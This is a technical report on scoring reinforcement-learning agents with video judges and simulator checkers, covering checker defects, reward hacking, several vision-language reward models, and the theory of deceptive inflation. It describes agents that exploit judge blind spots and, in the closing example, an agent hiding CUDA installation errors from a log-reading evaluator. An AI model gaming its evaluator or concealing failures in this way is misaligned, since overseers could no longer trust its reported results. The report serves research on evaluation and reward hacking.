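# Judging reinforcement-learning agents from video: how the scores are made, where they go wrong, and how trained agents exploit them

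## Environment reward and the view from outside

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program to act. The program tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make higher rewards more likely. Walking robots, Go-playing programs and software that operates a desktop computer have all learned this way. A few lines of code can compute the reward for some tasks, but for others a person or a model has to watch a recording of the attempt and decide whether it worked.

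Take a robot arm in a kitchen with one instruction: put the red cup in the cupboard. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its camera images and joint readings into its next movement. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and its record also goes by the names rollout and trajectory. The word *agent* covers the whole system, policy and arm together. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim of training as finding the policy π with the highest value of

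$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over the ways an episode can turn out. For the cup, the simplest scheme gives no reward until the end of the episode, then 1 if the cup is in the cupboard and 0 if it is not. End-of-episode scores like this have become standard in much of robotics, according to Lee and colleagues, whose dataset grades each episode from 1 to 5 so that partial progress gets some credit. Training runs many episodes, makes the movements from the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats. This process depends on the task only through the score, so it optimises a wrong score just as hard as a correct one.

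A simulator computes the score from the *state*, which records where every object is, how it is turned and what it touches. A programmer writes a short rule, such as "the centre of the cup lies inside the cupboard and the gripper has let go", and the simulator applies it. The rule is called a *rule-based check* or success checker, and its result is the *environment reward*. A *judge* is a person or model that scores the episode using only an *observation*, the pixels recorded from wherever the camera was placed. Most automatic judges are now *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text or with a score. Scoring an agent without reading the environment reward is called *reward-free evaluation*.

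### What the camera misses

Many different states produce the same picture. A half-shut cupboard door can hide the shelf, or the robot's own arm can block the view. A single camera at worktop height gives little sense of depth, so a cup in front of the open cupboard can look the same as a cup inside it. The camera also doesn't show force, so fingers gripping a cup look nearly the same as fingers resting against it.

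A judge can also miss what happens between frames. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera. In a twenty-second attempt, the evenly spaced frames are more than two seconds apart, which is long enough for the arm to knock over a glass or drop the cup and catch it again. The clip may also stop before the cup has settled. People can't always tell what happened from video either. One person labelled 200 clips for Chen, each from a different public robot dataset, and marked 65 as unclear. The accuracy figures for that collection cover only the other 135, so they don't measure how well a judge does on the third of clips where the evidence is poor.

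Sometimes the missing fact is about what happened earlier. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that score how far a robot has got, points out that similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what came before. For example, a final frame with the red cup on the shelf proves little if the cup was there at the start.

Agents that operate computers present a similar problem. If an agent is told to export a spreadsheet as a CSV file, the last screenshot may show only the spreadsheet, not whether the file is on the disk, in the right folder and with the right contents. A setting changed in a menu is also invisible once the menu is closed. OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer-use tasks, therefore runs a program at the end of each task to inspect the machine itself, according to a review by the research organisation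 Epoch AI.

An unobstructed view of the end of an episode can contain most of the information needed to tell success from failure, and more than the robot's joint data does. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that real misses occurred, then kept 500 episodes of each task that a crude check on the joint data had passed as successes. The simulator's state showed that 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed. A detector using only joint velocities caught 97% of the failed transfers in a held-out test but only 65% of the failed insertions. A detector using three measurements from the final camera image (the object's position in the frame and its apparent size) caught 99% and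 94%. However, this was a clean simulation of two tasks with a scripted controller, and Bedi regards the joint-velocity figures as optimistic because they depend on differences that real sensor noise would hide.

### Why anyone uses a judge

This richer state isn't available in a real kitchen, where no list of object positions exists. Getting one would mean putting a tag on the cup and a sensor on the shelf, then starting again for the next task. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider rewards that read state practical in simulators and specially instrumented settings, but a poor fit for open-ended physical scenes. The usual alternatives on real robots are people who label every episode by hand, or reward formulas that engineers tune by long trial and error. Lee and colleagues attribute the limited use of reinforcement learning on physical robots to the shortage of good rewards.

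A second difficulty is defining success. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers can program a success test for a game or a simple control task, but that many real goals are vague about what counts. Its example is an instruction to write an entertaining story. "Put the cup away neatly" is vague in the same way.

Good checks take more work than people expect, even when the state is fully readable and the task is routine. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OSWorld went through four rounds of checking, totaling over 400 hours, before its first release in 2024. Outside users still found about 300 problems, which took roughly ten people two months to fix. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them could reasonably be double-spaced or not,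 so a check that accepted only one of those answers rejected correct work. A general-purpose judge looks cheap by comparison. Chen puts the computing cost of his at about 19 US cents per thousand episodes, not counting the cost of handling the video.

### Reporting, selecting, training

A judge makes a *false positive* error when it accepts a failed episode as a success, and a *false negative* error when it rejects a successful one. How much each error matters depends on how the score is used.

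A judge's errors do the least harm when it only measures how good a finished agent is, because they don't affect the policy. Suppose the robot shelves the cup in 20% of attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The *perceived success*, the rate that the judge reports, is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, against a *true success* of 20%. A tester who has measured both error rates on a hand-labelled sample can recover the true rate: (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. The correction holds only if the error rates are right for this particular policy, since policies differ in the kinds of failure they produce.

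Using the score to select which episodes to keep, for instance as examples for another robot to imitate, is riskier. With the same judge, 69% of the accepted episodes are real successes and the rest are failures labeled as successes. If the robot had succeeded only 5% of the time, real successes would make up 32% of the accepted episodes. Bedi describes how, in imitation learning, a failed episode enters the training set as a positive example and nothing in the data marks it as bad. The risk is limited because selection can only choose among things the policy already did.

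Training on the score removes that limit. A judge's score used for training is called a *learned reward*, though researchers also use the term when the score only selects a policy. Training is mostly repeated selection, and a toy calculation shows the effect of the repetition. Suppose the robot still shelves the cup in 20% of attempts and the judge still accepts 90% of those. In one attempt per thousand, the cup now ends up on the worktop at a spot where it appears from the camera's angle to be on the shelf, and the judge accepts all of these failures. It accepts 10% of all other failures, as before. Each round keeps the accepted episodes and trains a new policy to reproduce them in the same proportions.

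| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Cup really in the cupboard | Cup only appears to be | Success the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.4% | 66% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.8% | 90% |
| 50 | 51% | 49% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The judge helps a great deal for the first few rounds. Then the rare failure that looks like success takes over, because the judge accepts it 100% of the time but accepts real successes only 90% of the time. The success rate the judge reports rises throughout. False negatives are partly responsible, since the look-alike would have levelled off at about half a percent if the judge had also accepted every real success. Real training is messier, and worse in one respect, because a policy that explores can find look-alikes that were absent from the starting mix.

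*Reward hacking* is the name for this outcome: the training score goes up without the agent achieving what the designers meant the score to measure. The phrase suggests cunning, but the arithmetic above needs none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, draw the same curve as the typical pattern, with true reward rising and then falling while the proxy (the stand-in that training optimises) continues upward. They also give an exact definition. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected totals that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

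$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a switch from π to π′ looks like an improvement on one measure and is a loss on the other. Not every omission has this effect. In their example a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. A reward that forgets the kitchen never reverses the ranking of two cleaning plans. A reward that counts only the attic does, since it puts cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The reassurance is thin, because it depends on a restricted menu of policies. Once a policy may also choose its actions at random, in any proportions, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards which rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. The definition asks only whether a bad switch exists. It doesn't predict that training will find it.

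Whether training finds errors in the judge depends largely on how far the policy moves from its starting behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the behaviour of some starting policy, and shows that optimising the proxy can break the correlation. A judge's measured accuracy is similarly limited to the episodes in the test and others like them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as a push toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Chen offers his judge as a possible reward but has not measured its effect on training. He warns that a robot's controller could exploit the judge's errors or end an attempt too early.

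### The simulator can be wrong too

The simulator's reward, which this report has so far treated as ground truth, is also a proxy. A programmer wrote the rule that computes it, usually with one way of doing the task in mind.

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checkers of 142 simulated robot tasks from three current benchmarks. A language-model agent read each instruction and the matching code, guessed where the two would disagree, and built those situations in the simulator. The audit found 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, where the checker passes an attempt that doesn't satisfy the instruction, and 21 were silent failures, where it rejects one that does. One checker for placing an object on a stand passed a computer mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres up, because the code checked only for the command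 to open the fingers, not whether they had opened. Another counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as being inside it. A third rejected a digit 8 for being upside down. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a hand-made list of 22 benchmark bugs, includes a kitchen task that counts as done before the robot has moved, because the starting counter and the destination counter are the same.

Computer tasks have the same faults. Epoch AI judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks to have serious errors. An agent asked for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th passes only if it also sets both times to noon, which the request doesn't mention. An agent asked to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet passes if it sets any lower zoom, even an unreadable 10%.

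A deliberate search found the defects in the robot benchmarks, so their number is a poor guide to how often an ordinary policy runs into one. Song and colleagues measured that separately by repairing the checkers and scoring the same episodes with both the original and repaired versions. Between 0.9% and 9.1% of verdicts changed for most policies, and none changed for two of them. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Scores on single tasks changed much more. On a task that asks the robot to click a bell, one policy's score fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper had been stopping above the bell without touching it.

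When a judge and a simulator disagree, their scores alone don't show which one is wrong. Suppose the simulator passes an attempt with the red cup and the judge fails it. The judge is wrong if the cup is on the shelf, hidden by the door, but the simulator is wrong if the gripper is still holding the cup inside the cupboard after an "open" command. If instead the simulator fails the attempt and the judge passes it, the cup may be on the worktop in front of the cupboard, which makes the judge wrong, or on the shelf a few centimetres from the spot the programmer had in mind, which makes the simulator wrong. Song and colleagues used outside views of the scene to overturn simulator verdicts. They rendered each scene from several cameras, gave the images to a separate vision-language model that was not given the code, and had two people confirm every defect that remained. A study that counts every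 disagreement with the simulator as the judge's mistake will therefore blame the judge for some errors in the simulator's code.

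## How a video model turns a recording into a score

The best guide to a video model's errors is what it learned to predict, because it has no explicit rule that a programmer could check line by line for mistakes. Most designs predict something that usually accompanies success, rather than success itself, and that is easier to find training data for, such as whether a clip fits a sentence or how late in a demonstration a frame comes. Their scores go wrong when what they predict doesn't match whether the agent succeeded.

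### Matching a clip to a sentence

MineCLIP, a judge for the video game Minecraft, measures how well a clip fits an instruction. Players roam a world made of blocks and build whatever they like, so the game has no score of its own to train on. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, took 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of people playing and paired each with the words spoken over it, without labelling any clip as a success or a failure. One network turns the frames of a clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the words. Training moves each clip's embedding closer to the embedding of its own words and further from those of other clips' words.

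During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the instruction, say "shear a sheep", and with several wrong ones, such as "milk a cow". The comparison gives each instruction a probability. If P_t is the probability of the right instruction at step t, and N is the number of instructions compared, the reward is

$$r_t = \max\!\Big(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\; 0\Big)$$

Subtracting 1/N removes the score a random guess would get. Agents trained with this correction milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes on average, compared with 8.6% for agents trained on the raw probability.

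People who narrate a game talk about what is on the screen, so footage of a player facing a sheep with shears in hand matches "shear a sheep" before any wool has come off. An agent can therefore score well just by being in the right kind of scene. Fan and colleagues found this problem with stationary objects, such as a portal that the agent had to find. An agent could learn to stare at the portal without going any nearer. They instead rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next, P_t − P_{t−1}, so that staring steadily gets no reward. This method doesn't suit every task, though. Agents trained with it milked the cow in only 7.6% of episodes.

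MineCLIP comes in two versions, and the faster one averages the embeddings of a clip's 16 frames. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of a cupboard door opening gets the same score as that clip played backwards. The slower version processes the frames as a sequence and can score the two differently.

The published success rates don't show how well agents learn from the MineCLIP score alone. On the eight tasks where the game's code could detect success, the agents also received a reward for real success. On the other four, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward and was also used to classify whether the trained agents had succeeded. Those four rates therefore measure success as classified by MineCLIP, although its classifications closely matched people's labels on episodes of the same tasks.

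### Predicting the next frame

VIPER needs no instruction, only videos of experts doing the task well. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to predict each frame of such videos from the frames before it, then freeze the model. When a new agent practises, its reward at each step is the log-probability that the model gives to the frame that actually came next:

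$$r_t = \ln p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t)$$

Here x_t is the frame at step t, and k sets how far back the model looks. An agent that moves like the experts produces frames that the model predicts well, so it earns more reward. The method came close to expert level on a suite of 15 simulated control tasks. However, the experts were agents that had already learned from the true reward, and the training videos were the best 50 of 1,000 episodes for each task. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such footage is hard to obtain in the real world.

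A video can be probable without showing a success or even looking like an expert's. Escontrela and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails, yet nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more mixed sequences. Similarly, an agent that maximizes probability is aiming for the most probable video, which may not resemble what experts typically do.

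A robot can score well by standing still, because little changes from one frame to the next in most videos and a model can safely predict that nothing will move. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the model gave high probability to motionless episodes, and the policies trained on its scores rarely moved or touched anything. Using only every fourth frame helped, because the expert's arm then moved visibly between frames.

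The mathematical answer is to match the whole range of expert videos instead of looking for the single likeliest one. Let q be the distribution of the agent's videos and p that of the expert's, as the model has learned it. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - H(q)$$

The first term shrinks as VIPER's reward grows. The second, H(q), is the entropy of the agent's videos, which is larger when they are more varied. Maximising the reward alone leaves out the second term, so Escontrela and colleagues add a bonus for exploration. Without it, the agent's behaviour collapsed.

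The model also predicts everything in the picture, relevant or not. In the kitchen example, a robot that copies the expert's every movement after dropping the cup matches more of the predicted picture than a robot that shelves the cup by a route no expert took. In the experts' videos of Pong, a table-tennis game, the opponent's score is always zero. When the opponent scored against a learning agent, the scoreboard showed something the model had never seen, the reward became noisy and the agent played erratically. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable. The model can also miss small details that matter. It works on a compressed version of each image, and with too much compression it can lose the ball in the game Breakout.

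### Asking whether the task was done

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?" The model receives a clip of eight frames, one per second. Human raters had watched each full episode and marked whether and when it succeeded. A majority vote determined whether the episode counted as a success, and the median of the marked times determined when. A clip is labeled "yes" if it ends in a state of success and "no" otherwise.

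This training target is a person's verdict, so it comes closer to success than any similarity or probability does. Combining the clip verdicts into one for the whole episode can still introduce errors. For tasks with a robot arm and gears, Du and colleagues pass an episode if the first clip shows failure and the last shows success. This rule rejects an episode in which the cup was on the shelf from the start. In a simulated household, some tasks are actions that may leave no trace at the end, such as hitting a candle with a pillow. There, an episode passes if any clip gets a "yes", which gives a failed episode many chances to pass. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed clips, and its errors are independent, a failed episode of ten clips passes about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

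The wording of the question also makes the 2023 model's grasp of success sound more general than it was. The model had mostly learned what success looks like in particular tasks. Its household training set held 1.4 million clips. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so that guessing scores 50%) of 83% on new episodes of familiar tasks, but 59% on tasks it had not trained on. On first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs, it scored 99% on the training videos and 62% on new ones.

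### Scoring how far the robot has got

A "yes" at the end of an episode doesn't show which movements helped. Many recent judges therefore estimate progress, often as a number from 0 to 1 for every frame. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that changes in this estimate can serve as a reward at each step. Suppose a judge watches the robot put away the red cup:

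| Step | What happens | Progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arm reaches towards the cup | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | The fingers grip the cup | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | The arm lifts it | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 3 | The cup falls back on the worktop | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 4 | The fingers grip it again | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 5 | The cup is on the shelf | 1.00 | +0.60 |

The rewards add up to 0.90, which is the last progress score minus the first. Lifting and dropping the cup repeatedly gains nothing, because each fall subtracts what the lift added (though not exactly, if later rewards count for less). If the reward at each step were the progress score itself, the robot could hold the cup in front of the cupboard and collect 0.60 per step until the episode ended, just as the Minecraft agent stared at its portal. Rewarding changes in the score doesn't protect against a wrong final score, though. If the judge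 gives 1.00 to a cup that only appears to be on the shelf, the robot still receives the full 0.90.

Robometer is a progress judge of this frame-by-frame kind. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built it on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. It takes an instruction and eight frames, and for each frame it uses only that frame and the earlier ones. In an expert demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is simply

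$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

A second output predicts whether the task is complete, with the last frame of a demonstration as the only positive example. In the third part of the training, the model compares two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. This lets Liang and colleagues use failed attempts without labeling how far each one got, because a failed attempt only needs to rank below an expert's. Other pairs set a video of the right task against a video of a different task, or an expert video against a copy that runs partly backwards. The training data contain over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, together with human and simulated videos.

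The formula t/T measures elapsed time, so if the demonstrator spends half the video lining up the gripper, the target reaches 0.5 before the cup has moved. It also keeps rising through every pause. Wang, Niu and colleagues criticise time-based labels for this reason. In their dataset, people mark the stages of each task and the frames where something goes wrong. The progress target falls during a mistake and rises again during the recovery.

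They also point out that averaging can produce the wrong score. A picture of a half-open cupboard could come early in the task, when the robot is opening the door, or late, when it is closing the door. A model that assigns equal probability to progress scores of 0.2 and 0.8 will report 0.5 if it averages them, which is wrong in both cases. Robometer averages this way, over ten bands of progress. Wang, Niu and colleagues propose a model that keeps a running memory of earlier frames and picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate.

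RoboReward gives each whole episode a single grade from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose grades after comparing learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies learned faster from a progress score than from a success-or-failure score. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can apply them more consistently. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and a 2 means a small one. A 3 means the episode made good progress but missed a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 means it missed a single minor one, and a 5 means it met them all.

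The rubric covers only the final state. A robot that breaks a glass on the way to the cupboard can still earn a 5, unless the instruction mentions the glass. The labelling instructions also treat whether the gripper has let go as minor, so a cup that is on the shelf but still in the robot's grip can earn a 4. A 4 may be a fair grade for partial progress, but it is a poor measure of success if the training method treats it as nearly as good as a 5.

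Rank-Then-Act avoids absolute scores altogether. Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, were worried about a shortcut. A model that sees frames in their original order can produce steadily rising scores without looking at the pictures. They therefore keep the first frame in place, shuffle the rest, and have a vision-language model assign each frame a rank. It trains on expert videos, with a reward for recovering the true order. Afterwards the model stays fixed, and every 15 steps it ranks a shuffled set of the agent's recent frames. The agent's reward is the Spearman correlation between those ranks and the real order. With n frames and no ties, this is

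$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between the predicted and true positions of frame i. If the model ranks five frames 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the sum of squares is 2 and the reward is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A fully reversed order would give −1.

The correlation measures whether the frames seem to progress in order, but not how far they progress. A stretch that takes the task from 10% to 15% complete can earn the same reward as one that finishes it, so the total reward no longer has to equal the progress made. To test this, Maksyuta and colleagues joined forward and reversed stretches of video into a cycle that made no overall progress. When the correlation covered only a very short stretch at a time, the total reward still kept rising. Medium stretches avoided this, but long ones weakened the signal almost to zero. On some simulated robot tasks, the method also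 gave high scores to failed attempts in which the robot moved plausibly.

Maksyuta and colleagues trained the ranking model on videos of people assembling sofas, then used it to reward agents in Catrap, a puzzle game for the Game Boy. The agents solved one level every time, but a harder one only 7% of the time. This suggests that the model relies partly on very general signs of progress. Such signs help it score new tasks, but they can also appear when a robot confidently does the wrong thing.

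### What successful demonstrations leave out

In videos of a robot successfully putting a cup on a shelf, time, the arm's movements and the state of the task all advance together. A model trained only on such videos can predict progress in them without error by tracking the cup, the arm or the general look of a finished routine. These cues disagree only when the robot fails. If the cup slips out halfway, the arm may still reach the shelf, open its fingers and withdraw, and the training videos include no example showing that this ending deserves a low score.

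Liang and colleagues measured the effect by training Robometer in three ways and testing each version on robots and scenes from outside the training data:

| Training | Match with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on demonstrations only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
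| With comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column of figures is the correlation between predicted progress and time. The second is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it gets wrong. The third is the average difference in the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version trained on demonstrations alone barely separates success from failure, although all three versions do very well on the first measure. A test that uses only successful videos would not reveal this weakness.

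Videos of failures are scarce because most large robot datasets were collected for imitation, so they mostly show successes. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from a collection of about a million successful demonstrations. One method pairs a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The other method cuts the video short and leaves the instruction unchanged. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the grades, and people verified only the test set.

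Removing these artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the five-grade scale from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. The improvement from artificial failures is large, but much of the test set consists of failures made in the same two ways. On the test's real attempts by robot policies, which people graded, the error was 0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without them. Every version had trained on other real attempts from that source, which may explain why the extra data did not lower the error there. These results show that artificial failures help a judge recognise when a robot did the wrong task or left it unfinished, but not how much they help with botched attempts.

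Negative examples made by editing or relabelling recordings probably differ from real failures. A shortened video shows a robot that hasn't finished yet, and a changed instruction shows a robot doing a different task well. A reversed video of a cup being lifted shows it sinking smoothly back to the worktop, whereas a dropped cup would bounce or roll. Wang, Niu and colleagues warn that reversed video can be physically implausible and may not capture real mistakes and recoveries. Du and colleagues took their negative examples for the first-person videos from the moments before each action took effect, so those examples also teach a model to recognise an unfinished action more than a failed attempt.

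Mistakes are rare even in a dataset made to capture them. Wang, Niu and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles. Only 1.3% of the frames are marked as errors, and every episode ends in success. Liang and colleagues expect Robometer to miss some rare or subtle failures because there are too few examples of them, and to miss a weak grip until its effects become visible.

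### Measures that ignore the task

Researchers can also score an agent without specifying a task. Those who study machine curiosity have proposed several *intrinsic objectives*, quantities that an agent can try to increase in any environment, such as the variety of what it sees. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tested how well three of these objectives track the environment reward and similarity to human play.

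The recordings cover seven agents in each of three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and five of the seven in a Minecraft wood-chopping task. They total 2.1 billion steps. One agent pressed buttons at random, another did nothing, and a third trained on the game's reward. The other four used two curiosity methods, RND and ICM, each once with the game's reward and once without.

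To make the calculation manageable, Matusch and colleagues shrank every frame to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and treated each distinct result as one "screen". They then counted how often each agent went from one screen to another by each action. All three measures come from these counts:

- Input entropy is −Σ X_i ln X_i, where X_i is the share of the agent's time spent on screen i. It is high for an agent that sees many screens about equally often.
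- Information gain is the drop in uncertainty about which screen follows from each screen and action, once the agent's record is known.
- Empowerment is H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′), the amount that the next screen x′ reveals about the action a, given the current screen x. It is high when different actions have visibly different effects.

Similarity to human play is the number of screens that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Across the 26 pairs of agent and game, the correlations were:

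| Measure | With similarity to human play | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that input entropy and information gain may be better guides than task reward for designing agents that behave like human players. Their data support this only weakly. Input entropy and human similarity both depend on which screens an agent visited, so some of the correlation between them may come from that shared dependence. The agent that did nothing scored lowest or near lowest on every measure in every game, which probably raised all the correlations. The overlap with human players was also very small, at most 3.5% of screens in Breakout and 0.004% in Minecraft. Within single games, the correlations between the three measures and task reward ranged from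 0.59 to 0.98 in Minecraft but from 0 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. No single game had enough agents for statistical significance.

These measures don't show whether an agent followed an instruction, because their formulas don't include the instruction. A robot gets the same input entropy for the same video whether it was told to put the cup away or take it out. A robot that threw dishes around the kitchen would probably score higher than one that did either task. Two of the measures, information gain and empowerment, also need a log of the agent's actions, which a video doesn't contain.

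In Minecraft, the agent that pressed random buttons had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different pictures. In Seaquest, the RND agent trained without the game's reward, on a bonus for unfamiliar screens, had the highest input entropy. It earned about a twelfth of the best agent's task reward and slightly less than the random agent.

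## What theory says about training on appearances

Similarity scores, progress estimates and yes-or-no answers come from very different models, but all depend only on the recording. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training on such a score selects for. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that model's scores. Very little of the argument depends on the evaluator being a person.

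### How good an episode looks

Let s be the sequence of states in an episode, and let G(s) be its true total reward. The agent sees the states, but the evaluator sees only observations. The *observation kernel* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Multiplying these probabilities along an episode gives P(o | s), the probability that the evaluator sees the recording o when the sequence of states is s. A fixed camera without noise has a deterministic kernel, so each state produces exactly one picture, although many states can produce the same one.

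The evaluator has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the evaluator gives to each possible episode s′ after seeing o. How good an episode looks, and how good a policy looks on average, are then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')\Big], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

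The true objective J(π) is the average of G(s) itself. Suppose a success is worth 1, and an evaluator who sees a recording in which the red cup appears to be on the shelf is 80% sure that it is there. Every episode that produces this recording then has a G_obs of 0.8, including those where the cup is on the worktop.

In Proposition 4.1, Lang and colleagues state that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal under the reward that RLHF learns. This follows from their assumption that the evaluator prefers recording o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where V is the value the evaluator believes each recording to have, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets how consistent the choices are. Inverting σ turns the choice frequencies into differences in V, so enough comparisons reveal V up to a constant. Ordinary RLHF then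 uses V as though the evaluator's beliefs about what happened were correct.

Using a video judge's score directly as the reward removes the comparison step. The score replaces G_obs, and J_obs is its average. If the judge outputs only yes or no, J_obs is the perceived success rate and J is the true success rate.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate an episode:

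$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages over a policy's episodes. With a yes-or-no judge, Ē⁺ is the share of all episodes that are accepted failures, and Ē⁻ is the share that are rejected successes. Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy π can have relative to a reference policy π_ref:

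- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The policy looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy does less well.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of an hour-long meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor is better informed, but the hour was badly spent. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation in this sense without representing the evaluator.

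Theorem 4.5 concerns two policies. One, π\*, is truly optimal but doesn't maximise J_obs. The other, π_obs, maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal. With deterministic observations, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, which requires Ē⁺ to rise or Ē⁻ to fall. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

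*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the evaluation error, J_obs − J, must grow by at least as much as the true return, J, falls.

The identity holds for any fixed way of scoring episodes, whether or not the score comes from beliefs. The theorem therefore also covers a vision-language model that has no explicit beliefs about the cupboard, as long as training actually maximises the average score it gives, on the same scale as the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover exact ties. If a false success gets the same score as the best real policy, J_obs doesn't favour either, and the outcome depends on other factors, such as which behaviour is easier to learn.

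### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The evaluator reads only a log. The driver earns 1 point, a working CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a command that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points, because the evaluator minds the concealment.

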